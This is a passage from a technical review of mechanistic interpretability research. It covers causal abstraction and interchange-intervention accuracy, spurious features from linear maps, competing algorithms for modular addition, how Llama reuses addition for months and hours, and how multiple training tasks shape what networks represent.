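Their second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first name or the second. The team tested Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

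The search clearly failed for only one algorithm, which copies the first object in the hierarchical equality task and then works out the answer in a single step. It stayed near 50% with every type of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to represent it. Trivial maps are harder to find for some algorithms than for others.

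### Limits on the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, including rotations, which cannot store a separate answer for every swap. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map's IIA was almost perfect from the start, so the linear result looks more like a fact about the model. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

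A linear map will also miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector encoded the symbol, and its size encoded the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but networks are not guaranteed to use only linear codes. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that linear maps may miss real variables, while unrestricted maps will find any variable at all.

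Another remedy is to test the map on inputs that were not used in the search. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences made from familiar names, but IIA was low when the names were also new. A random split of the examples is therefore too weak a test, because the test examples have to contain new items. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues applied the same standard to behaviour in 2020, when they tested their networks only on unfamiliar objects.

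Researchers can also take the complexity of the map into account. For the largest Pythia model, the simpler non-linear maps, with one or two layers, fitted perfectly only later in training. The fit became easier to find as the model learned, which is some evidence that training produced the variable. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a higher IIA justifies, and the same problem was left unsolved in the debate over how complex a probe should be. An untrained copy of the network is at least a practical baseline. If the same type of map fits the copy equally well, the fit is no evidence of what the network has learned.

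### Implementation and explanation

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem for the idea that an object implements a program whenever we can match its states to the program's states. On that definition, almost any object implements almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also affect one another in the way the program's parts do. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its maps satisfy even Chalmers's causal requirement.

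Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They hold that a network really implements every algorithm that fits it under some map, because the map gives perfect control, so that someone can use it to change B₁ without changing B₂. They think it would be hard to ask for more if the aim were only to explain one fixed behaviour of one system.

But researchers usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they have not tried, after further training, or on a task with no precise boundary. A look-up table of swaps does not help with any of these. Geiger and colleagues therefore separate implementation from explanation. A claim that a network implements an algorithm may be true but explain very little. It explains more when it lets people predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, they cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models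 would behave on altered versions of a task.

This defence keeps causal abstraction coherent, but if every algorithm fits in the minimal sense, a high IIA on the inputs used in the search is not enough to prefer one algorithm to another. Geiger and colleagues look to generalization for the missing evidence, much as Vafa and colleagues do.

### Spurious fits with linear maps

Linear maps can also create the appearance of a variable that the network never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can do this by linking two unrelated directions in a hidden state, one that separates the inputs into two groups and another that changes the output.

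The main example is deliberately absurd. In English, whether the verb is "is" or "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. Suppose a hidden state contains a value g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and a value n, which makes the verb plural if it is above 0. No later layer uses g. Both nouns are singular, so (g, n) is (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman".

The linear map (g, n) → (g, n − g) is invertible. It turns "man" into (−1, 0). If we replace the first coordinate with its value for "woman", we get (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the verb becomes plural. By this test, the model has a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine nouns.

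A rotation can do the same if the gap between the genders is larger. If g is −2 for one gender and 2 for the other, rotating by 45 degrees and swapping one coordinate gives g = 0 and n = 1, which again makes the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that such maps exist whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each is compact enough. The conditions are stricter for rotations than for linear maps in general.

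The team then looked for such features in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the whole hidden state, then applied a linear map to two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences.

The other main case tests a plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses a variable to record whether to carry a 1 when it adds two numbers. If so, replacing that variable's value during 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly looser map found it and worked well on held-out sums.

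Two further checks suggested that the carry variable was spurious. In the first, the team moved hidden states to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded the output at each. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the second check, the team deleted the two dimensions, and Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

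The gender case is convincing because English verbs do not agree with gender. The carry case is less certain, because the tens digit really does depend on the carry. The argument there rests on the pattern of outputs and on the deletion, and models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Even so, these maps were linear, fairly simple and successful on held-out examples, so the limits in the previous section would not have excluded them. Deletion instead tests whether the network needs the subspace when it runs without intervention.

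### Finding where an algorithm fits

So far, the problem has been fits that are too good. More often, IIA is somewhere in the middle, and the average hides which inputs the algorithm describes. Pîslar and colleagues dealt with this by combining several algorithms. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, start from the inputs instead:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
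2. Find the best available location for the variable.
3. Link two inputs if swapping the variable between them works in both directions. Then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the groups are not an accident of the sample.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small after training it to evaluate "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a statement about whether two tokens match. One early location held o₃ but seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups. In one, "o₁ and o₂" was always false, so the answer was o₃. In the other, it was always true, so the answer was always true. The value of o₃ looks like the final answer as long as we stay within one group.

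The team therefore added a variable for "o₁ and o₂". They repeated the procedure on that variable and found an earlier location for o₁. So GPT-2 was computing the formula in the order given, rather than the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)".

The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, which reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that Gemma finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs of inputs. The positional algorithm describes Gemma well at the ends of the list but badly in the middle. In the favourable group of inputs that the method picked out, the statement was usually one of the first three or the last. IIA in this group rose to 98% with a classifier based on Gemma's internal features.

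A high score within a group is good evidence for a variable only if the variable takes different values within that group. In a third test, Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that holds the language spoken in a city. IIA was only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Success is easy when both cities are English-speaking, because a swap should leave the answer unchanged. Swaps between languages mostly failed, and they conclude that the subspace does not represent language in general. The logic task's second group has the same problem, because the answer there is always true.

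The method also depends on the researcher to supply the task and the first hypothesis, and so far it has mostly dealt with one variable at a time.

### Modular addition

The longest-running dispute over rival algorithms concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 9 is 6. In general, adding a and b modulo n gives the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

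In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported how small transformers do modular addition. The networks place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to its value, and then add the angles. They do this at several frequencies at once, where the frequency is how many times the sequence of numbers goes around the circle. This algorithm became known as the Clock.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second algorithm, the Pizza, in which the network takes the average of the two points instead of adding their angles. If θₐ and θ_b are the two angles, the results are

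$$\text{Clock}=\big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big)$$

$$\text{Pizza}=\tfrac12\big(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b\big)$$

The table shows four pairs of numbers whose sum is 6 on a 12-hour clock.

| a and b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.87) |
| 1 and 5 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| 0 and 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 9 and 9 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

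The Clock puts every pair with the same sum at the same point. The Pizza spreads them along a line through the centre, so its result also depends on how far apart a and b are. Pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 0 and 6 or 1 and 7, all land at the centre, so the network needs another frequency to distinguish their sums.

Zhong and colleagues linked the algorithm a network used to its attention mechanism. Networks that learned how much attention to give each number used the Clock, while networks with fixed, equal attention used the Pizza. Some networks seemed to use both. A small change in design had apparently produced a different algorithm from the same data, which is evidence against the idea that a simple task would reveal a common solution.

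Two papers from 2025 dispute that reading. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one general procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency likewise narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the frequencies together pick out one. The sets are only approximate, because the frequencies need not divide n exactly.

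This account predicts that a network needs only about log n frequencies, and the team found this in networks of several designs across a wide range of n. But networks with a single hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number used every available frequency, about n/2. Adding a layer or a learned vector for each number sharply reduced the number of frequencies.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, looking at the neurons for one frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation and formed the same filled disc, which is the Pizza's pattern. The neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark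 of a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

A network's design still affects the shape its neurons form. When a simpler network received the vectors for a and b side by side, instead of added together, its neurons kept the two angles separate and formed a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. Adding the two angles' coordinates together turns this surface into the disc.

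Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare their procedure to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. At that level of detail, the disc and the doughnut are two versions of one algorithm. A broader description is true of more networks but predicts less about each one, such as which pairs of numbers it will handle less well. The history also gives reason for caution, since the Clock had passed experiments in which researchers deleted parts of the network.

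Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to compare two networks without first identifying their algorithms. They modify parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour, which produces a family of networks that should all work in the same way. The two original networks count as equivalent if hidden states are no more alike within a family than between the two families.

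To test this, they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and converted them into transformers. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. On a scale where 1 means the families are indistinguishable, versions of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and a sorting program compared with a counting program averaged 0.01. The method can therefore measure degrees of similarity, which makes it suitable for a case like modular addition. But these networks were built by hand from known programs, and trained networks may be less tidy.

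Checks like these can make a claim about one task sound, but they don't make it more general. If a variable survives a restricted map, unfamiliar items, a comparison with an untrained copy and a deletion test, the map is unlikely to have created it. Every network in the dispute over modular addition may place numbers on the same circles, but each was trained only to add them. The experiments cannot show whether the same circles would help a network subtract two numbers or decide which is larger.

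## Whether the same variable serves different tasks

If a variable is general, moving its value from one task to another should have a predictable effect. Researchers have tested this by moving values between small networks that each learned a single task, and within large language models that perform many tasks.

### Moving a variable between two networks

Two networks that learned the same task separately still have different coordinates, so copying numbers directly from one to the other would be meaningless. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, dealt with this by extending distributed alignment search to a pair of networks. The method learns a matrix R for each network, consisting of a rotation and a change of scale, and swaps part of the converted hidden state:

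$$h_{\text{new}}=R_1^{-1}\big((1-D)\,R_1h_{\text{base}}+D\,R_2h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here the base state comes from network 1 and the source state from network 2. As before, D selects the coordinates to replace. Network 1 then continues from the new state, and the swap succeeds if the output is correct for the transferred value.

The matrices have to work in all four directions, from each network to the other and between two runs of each network. The reported IIA is the lowest of the four, so the chosen coordinates must hold a value that both networks use in their own computation.

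Model stitching, an older method, is less strict. It learns a single map from the first network's whole hidden state to the second's, and checks whether the second network still behaves correctly. Such a map can rely on information that the first network doesn't use. For example, the tiny adding network has the hidden state (a + b, a + b + c, c) and output weights 0, 1 and 0, so only the second value affects its output. A stitching map could pass the first and third values to another network that adds them, and the sums would be correct. The two networks would seem to work alike, although the first uses neither of those values. Model alignment search would reject this match, because swapping those values between two runs of the tiny network doesn't change its output.

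In GRUs that had learned to count, stitching worked almost perfectly even when the map could carry only two dimensions. Model alignment search needed about four dimensions, as did a search within a single network. Grant explains that stitching replaces the entire hidden state, so the map only has to produce one adequate state for each output.

The method also gave a low score to pairs of counting GRUs and transformers. This fits the finding in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* that the transformers recompute the count at each step. Two standard measures based on correlations between hidden states made these networks look more alike than the swaps did.

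### Counts, remaining steps and running totals

Grant varied the counting task to test how far a number variable carries over to other tasks. In one variant, the network responds with the number of objects modulo 4, and in another, it rounds the number to the nearest multiple of 3. After seven objects, the correct number of responses is three in the first variant and six in the second, instead of seven. All these networks can begin by counting objects, so a match between them would be fairly easy to achieve.

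Step-by-step arithmetic is a harder comparison. A network receives the number of operations, then carries them out one at a time, as in "4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13". It has to keep track of two numbers, the running total and the number of operations left. In this example, they are 7 and 2 after the first operation.

Suppose a counting network has counted three objects, and an arithmetic network has a running total of 7 and two operations remaining. If the count can replace the number of operations remaining, moving it into the arithmetic network should cause three more operations instead of two, still starting from 7. If the count can replace the running total, the arithmetic should continue from 3.

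The count aligned well with the operations remaining and less well with the running total. The method could transfer running totals between two arithmetic GRUs, so it can find them. Part of the gap came from the range of values, since totals go up to 20 but there are never more than ten operations. When Grant used only totals from 1 to 10, the IIA rose a lot but stayed below the level for operations remaining. The count also aligned less well with the arithmetic networks when it came from GRUs trained with one token for both objects and responses. A rotation had failed to isolate a clean count in those GRUs.

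These results are evidence against a single number variable that networks use for every purpose. Grant concludes that the GRUs may represent numbers for arithmetic differently from numbers for counting. The difference may come from how the tasks use the numbers. A count of remaining responses and a count of remaining operations both go down by one at a time and end the sequence at zero, whereas the network has to combine a running total with many other numbers and print it. The networks may share a variable for "steps left" rather than one for number in general.

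The comparison covers only a few small GRUs for each task. It uses a separate matrix for each network, so a match means that two sets of values have the same arrangement, such as equal steps along a line. Each network learned only one task, so the comparison cannot show that one network would use the same variable for two tasks.

### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition for months, weekdays, 24-hour times and ordinary sums. To answer "What month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks trained on modular addition calculate with circles. Llama also arranges the 12 months in a circle where it reads the month's name, but it doesn't get the answer by moving six places around that circle.

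The team first ran distributed alignment search separately on months, weekdays, hours and addition. All four searches led to the last token of the question and a block of neurons in layer 18. For the three calendar and clock tasks, swaps of either input succeeded more than 95% of the time just before this block. Just after it, swaps of the input month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often and swaps of the answer succeeded 100% of the time, so the block was evidently combining the inputs.

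To test whether the block does the same calculation in all four tasks, the team moved sums from one task to another. If it does, moving the result of 6 + 8 into any question about months should produce "February". On the months task, this worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly on its own. The success rate was at least 40% on all three calendar and clock tasks.

The reverse swap, which moves the result of a problem like "six months after August" into an addition problem, is more revealing. These swaps usually produced the full sum, such as 14, and never the name of a month. The success rate was over 60%, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Llama could not have produced 14 this way if it had computed the result on a circle of 12, because 2 and 14 are the same point on that circle.

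Llama does use circles for the sum, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 arithmetic rather than the calendar. A number n sits at angle 2πn/T on a circle of period T, so 4 and 14 share a point on the circle of period 10 and lie on opposite sides of the circle of period 20. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on every circle, which would account for the answers that were 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama leaves out the hundreds in calendar questions because those questions never require them.

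They then trained probes on addition problems to locate these circles, and used the probes to edit the model's hidden state on calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. These edits worked in all the tasks, which is good evidence of a common encoding because the probes were trained only on addition. But the edits needed values ten times their natural size, so other parts of the hidden state probably influence the answer too.

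The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block. The team chose them because their output falls largely within the subspace for the sum. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Removing the 28 cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the block cut it only to 86%.

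The tasks share only part of their computation. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the two inputs through separate sets of weights, while in ordinary addition every neuron mixes them. Llama also has to convert the sum into a month or a day, and it does this badly. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but moving its hidden sum into an addition problem shows that it had computed the correct sum, 30. Among month questions that Llama got wrong, 63% of such swaps revealed the correct sum.

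This is the clearest case of reuse described here, and finding it required studying a broadly trained model. Experiments on small networks had correctly suggested that circles would matter, but they would have led a researcher to expect a period of 12. Llama applies one operation to several kinds of content, but the team did not test questions that go backwards, such as "four months before July", or questions about how far apart two months are. It remains open whether Llama could use the same sum to determine which of two totals is larger.

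### A transfer test with the candidates fixed in advance

Anyone who tries enough tasks, layers and subspaces will find some transfer by luck. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, guarded against this by fixing 36 candidates, the controls and the pass mark before looking at the confirmation data. (The plan was in a private record, not a public registry.)

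The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sets of 16 items with the same order: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111. Each set has three operations. "Next" and "previous" move one place and wrap around at the ends, and "mirror" swaps the first item with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

For one candidate, the test goes as follows:

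1. Ask Qwen for the number after 3 and, separately, for the number before 3.
2. Subtract the first hidden state from the second. The difference should represent the change from "next" to "previous".
3. Ask for the letter after i, and add the difference to that hidden state.
4. Check whether the probability moves from j, the letter after i, to h, the letter before it.

Shan repeated this for every item and in both directions between the two sets. A candidate had to outperform both random changes of the same size and the difference for a wrong pair of operations. It had to do so in both a construction stage, which Shan also used to choose layers 20 and 21, and a confirmation stage. The table shows all 36 results. The "full recipe" wording spells out the set and how it wraps around, while the "relation" wording describes only the next, previous or mirror relation.

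| Change of operation | Sets | Wording | Construction | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to previous | Integers, letters | Full recipe | Passed | Passed |
| Previous to next | Integers, letters | Full recipe | Passed | Failed |
| Next to mirror | Integers, letters | Full recipe | Passed | Not eligible |
| Mirror to next | Integers, letters | Full recipe | Passed | Not eligible |
| Mirror to next | Binary, integers | Relation | Passed | Failed |
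| Next to mirror | Binary, integers | Relation | Did not pass | Passed |
| Next to previous | Integers, letters | Relation | Did not pass | Passed |
| Previous to next | Integers, letters | Relation | Did not pass | Failed |
| The other 28 | All three pairs | Both | Did not pass | Not eligible |

One success in 36 candidates is not strong evidence against transfer, because 30 of them never reached the causal test in the confirmation stage. A candidate was eligible only if Qwen got at least 14 of 16 answers right on each operation in each set. None of the 12 candidates that paired binary strings with letters qualified, because Qwen was not accurate enough, so their results don't show whether it shares variables. Of the six candidates that Shan could test in the confirmation stage, three passed.

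One failed candidate, the change from "previous" to "next", also came close to passing. It uses the same differences as the successful candidate, with their signs reversed. Its p-value was 0.003, which rose to 0.097 after correction for 36 candidates, above the limit of 0.05.

The successful candidate had a moderate effect, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the effect of asking for the other operation. Random changes scored about 0.03, but the difference for a wrong pair of operations scored 0.29, so about half of the effect was not specific to the operation. The advantage over the wrong operation was 0.37 in one direction between the sets and 0.16 in the other, whereas a fully shared operation should work about equally well in both directions. A second software package gave the same figures, which confirms the code but adds no new evidence about Qwen.

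Shan also describes a study by Naganna and colleagues, who found neurons that Llama models use for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code alike. Copying the states of these neurons from a successful run into a failed one repaired more than 97% of matched addition and subtraction problems. Both runs in a matched problem had the same operation and numbers, so the copied states may simply have carried the answer. Shan's mapping from 3 to i avoids this problem because the two questions have different answers.

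### Vectors that depend on the format of a question

Transfer can also fail when only the presentation of a task changes. A language model that reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" will usually continue with "dirty". Researchers can summarize this relation between the words in a function vector, and adding the vector to the model's hidden state on another prompt often makes the model apply the relation there. They build the vector by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads, the components of a transformer that gather information from other tokens. They choose heads whose outputs help restore the right answer when the examples in the prompt are scrambled.

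Because function vectors work in new prompts, many researchers have treated them as representations of the relation itself. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and causes, in four models. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice English prompts. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts.

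The team then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The two searches found mostly different heads, and the top 20 from each never had more than four in common.

To compare the vectors' effects, the team used prompts that mix examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. Before any vector is added, Llama-3.1-70B favours the French translation when given "salty" and assigns "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, after the team added an antonym vector.

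| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | first piece of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encodes the language and layout of the prompts it was extracted from, along with the relation. The concept vector has a more consistent effect but, unlike the function vector, works only if the prompt already contains examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the components that drive performance are largely separate from those that represent the relation abstractly.

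The near-right angles are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Suppose each function vector has a large part for the format and a small part for the relation:

- antonym, open-ended: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- synonym, open-ended: (3, 0, 0, 1)
- antonym, multiple choice: (0, 3, 1, 0)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two open-ended vectors have a similarity of 0.9, the same as the average the team measured between function vectors within a format in Llama-3.1-70B. The two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 0.1, but their third coordinates are identical. Moving only the third coordinate would transfer the relation, whereas adding the whole multiple-choice vector would also transfer the format and could well produce a bracket. The experiments added whole vectors, so they don't show whether function vectors contain such a shared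 part.

Another test supports a partial link between the formats. When the team inserted attention head outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts, the heads that helped were again those behind the function vectors. The same heads causally affect the answers in both formats, even though their total outputs look very different.

### Four things that tasks can share

Saying that two tasks "share a representation" can mean at least four things. The table uses the example of a network that can both add a, b and c and answer "Is a + b greater than c?". It shows what the network could share between these tasks and the evidence needed to support each claim.

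| What the tasks share | Meaning for S = a + b | Finding that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | S is present during both tasks | A separate probe for each task recovers S |
| Location | The same layer, heads or neurons handle S in both | Separate searches pick out the same parts more often than chance, and disabling them harms both tasks |
| Encoding | The same pattern stands for S = 9 in both | A probe trained on one task reads S in the other without further training |
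| Use | Both tasks take S from that encoding | Moving S = 9 from an addition run into a comparison run changes the answer as the comparison rule predicts |

Tasks can share a variable in one respect but not in another. The same attention heads produce function vectors for different formats, but the vectors as a whole are encoded differently. Concept vectors are encoded more consistently, but they have little effect unless the prompt has already set up the task. The separate equations for GPT-OSS's tasks, with their task-specific roles, are at most evidence that the tasks share information.

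Llama's sums satisfy all four conditions for addition with numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Separate searches found the same layer and mostly the same neurons. Probes trained on addition also worked on the other tasks, and sums could be transferred between tasks in both directions. In Grant's experiments, a count could be transferred between networks only by using matrices to convert one encoding into the other. This shows that the networks arrange and use the values similarly, but two separate networks have no shared locations to compare.

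Location is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to overinterpret. One neuron can take part in several calculations, so disabling it may harm two tasks that share no variable. A successful swap across tasks is much stronger evidence, provided the value moved is not itself the answer. Swapping a finished answer shows only that both tasks produce their outputs in the same way. But if swapping in S = 9 makes the comparison network answer "yes", the network must have compared 9 with something.

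### What a failed transfer means

A failed swap shows that a particular value, taken from a particular place, did not have the predicted effect on the second task. That refutes the claim that this subspace supplies the variable to every task, but the model may still have a shared variable.

The model may not perform one of the tasks accurately enough for a fair test, as with most of Shan's candidates. It may also receive the right value but use it incorrectly later. Llama often has the correct sum for a month question but still names the wrong month, so swaps into addition can reveal a variable that would be missed in a test using only months. The swap may also move too much of the hidden state, bringing along the format of the original question, or too little, in which case copies elsewhere in the hidden state may override the swapped value.

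Two tasks might also encode the same variable differently. The adding network's neurons hold S + 2c and S − 2c, while neurons in a second task might hold S − c and S + c. Both pairs contain S, but copying either neuron directly from one task to the other would corrupt S. A conversion learned from examples could fix this, but as the previous section described, a flexible conversion may compute the answer itself.

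A failed swap between tasks is more informative when swaps within the second task succeed at the same place in the network. Grant's results for running totals nearly meet this standard. Grant could transfer running totals between arithmetic networks, and could transfer counts into those same networks as the number of operations remaining. Since both variables were accessible, the weaker match between counts and running totals is reasonable evidence that the networks encode them differently, at least when the comparison allows only a rotation and a change of scale.

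## How many and how varied the training tasks must be

Two tasks can share a variable only if keeping it helped the network during training. A network can sort letters without keeping their original order, and it can predict planets' paths with little information about their masses. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how many tasks, and what kinds, make a network keep everything that matters. Most of their answers rely on a simple idea that can be drawn on a graph.

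### Two quantities and two lines

Suppose that two quantities, x and y, determine the correct answer to every task. The network doesn't receive x and y directly, but its input depends on them in some complicated way, as a photograph depends on where an object stands. One task is to say whether 0.6x + 0.8y is greater than 0. On a graph of x and y, the points where 0.6x + 0.8y equals 0 form a straight line. At any other point, the value of 0.6x + 0.8y is the distance from that line, with a minus sign on the side where the answer is "no".

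The points (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4) are both 0.2 from the line, on the "yes" side. A network trained only on this task can treat them alike, so it can discard everything except one combination of x and y.

If we add a task in another direction, such as whether 0.8x − 0.6y is greater than 0, the network can no longer treat the two points alike, because their distances from the new line are 0.1 and −0.4. Together, the distances from the two lines locate any point on the paper. If they are 0.2 and 0.1, then x is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, and y is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.1.

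Repeating the original task with a different threshold does not help separate the two points. For example, asking whether 0.6x + 0.8y is greater than 0.3 gives a parallel line, and both points are at a signed distance of −0.1 from it. Adding more parallel lines would not help either, because the two points are at the same signed distance from every such line.

Even tasks in different directions can miss a hidden quantity. With a third quantity z, the tasks could be to decide whether x is positive, whether y is positive and whether x + y is positive, none of which depends on z. The tasks must span the hidden quantities. To check this, one can write each task's coefficients as a row, here (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and count the rows that are not sums of multiples of the rows before them. This count, called the rank, is 2 here, but spanning all three quantities requires a rank of 3.

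The weakness of this example is that a yes or no answer depends only on which side of the line a point is on, not on its distance from the line. Two lines divide the paper into four regions, and a network could answer both questions perfectly by storing only the point's region. Something other than the yes or no answers must therefore make the network represent distance.

### Why noise makes distance matter

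In the theorem that Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, proved, that something is noise. Their setting has four parts:

1. There are D hidden quantities, which together form a point x*.
2. At each time step, the network receives the point with fresh random noise added. The noise follows a bell curve of width σ in every direction. The network's input is a transformed version of this noisy point, and the transformation can be anything that never gives two different points the same result.
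3. Each of N tasks asks whether x* is on one side of a flat boundary. Task i has a direction cᵢ and a threshold bᵢ, and the answer is yes if cᵢ · x* is greater than bᵢ.
4. After each step, the network gives a probability of "yes" for every task at once.

Let C be the matrix whose rows are the directions. The theorem assumes that N is at least D, that C has full rank, that σ is above 0 and that the network's probabilities are exactly right given the inputs so far. Three conclusions follow:

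- The hidden state must contain μ, the best estimate of x* from the noisy observations. (For this kind of noise, μ is simply their average.)
- If the network produces its probabilities with an S-shaped function, as most do, a linear readout recovers μ to a close approximation.
- If the boundaries are random, the directions that represent different quantities approach right angles as N becomes much larger than D.

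The proof turns each probability back into a distance. If μ is far from a boundary, the noise has probably not carried the observations across it, so the right answer is close to 0% or 100%. If μ is near the boundary, the answer is close to 50%. After t observations, the correct probability for task i is

$$p_i=\Phi\left(\frac{k_i\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where kᵢ is the distance from μ to the boundary and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Take σ = 0.2 and four observations that average (0.2, 0.1). The two tasks on the graph paper then have probabilities of Φ(2) = 97.7% and Φ(1) = 84.1%. Anyone who knows σ and t can work backwards from these to the distances 0.2 and 0.1, and from the distances to the point. Phones can be located from their distances to several masts in much the same way. For any number of tasks, the formula is

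$$\mu=(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top(k+b)$$

and the matrix CᵀC has an inverse only if the tasks span the hidden quantities. Without noise, every correct probability would be 0 or 1, and nobody could recover the distances.

An observer could therefore calculate μ from the network's answers alone. Because the network computes those answers from its hidden state, the hidden state must also contain μ. The conclusion about linear readouts is stronger because it describes how the network arranges this information, but it doesn't show that the network would use μ for a new task.

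Real networks are never exactly right. If their errors are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered estimate should shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so adding tasks helps even after the existing ones span the space. The argument also applies to curved boundaries that are nearly flat at the scale of the noise.

### What networks learned from several tasks

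Experiments had pointed in this direction before the theorem. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks on three sets of images with ten artificial tasks each. Networks that learned all ten tasks at once usually separated the factors behind the images, such as shape and position, better than untrained networks or networks that learned one task. Whether better separation also improved performance depended on the set of images. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, reported a clearer benefit. They trained feedforward networks, which process each input in a single pass, on several tasks and found that the resulting representations supported reliable generalization to new tasks from few examples. This happened whether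 the networks learned from correct answers or from rewards.

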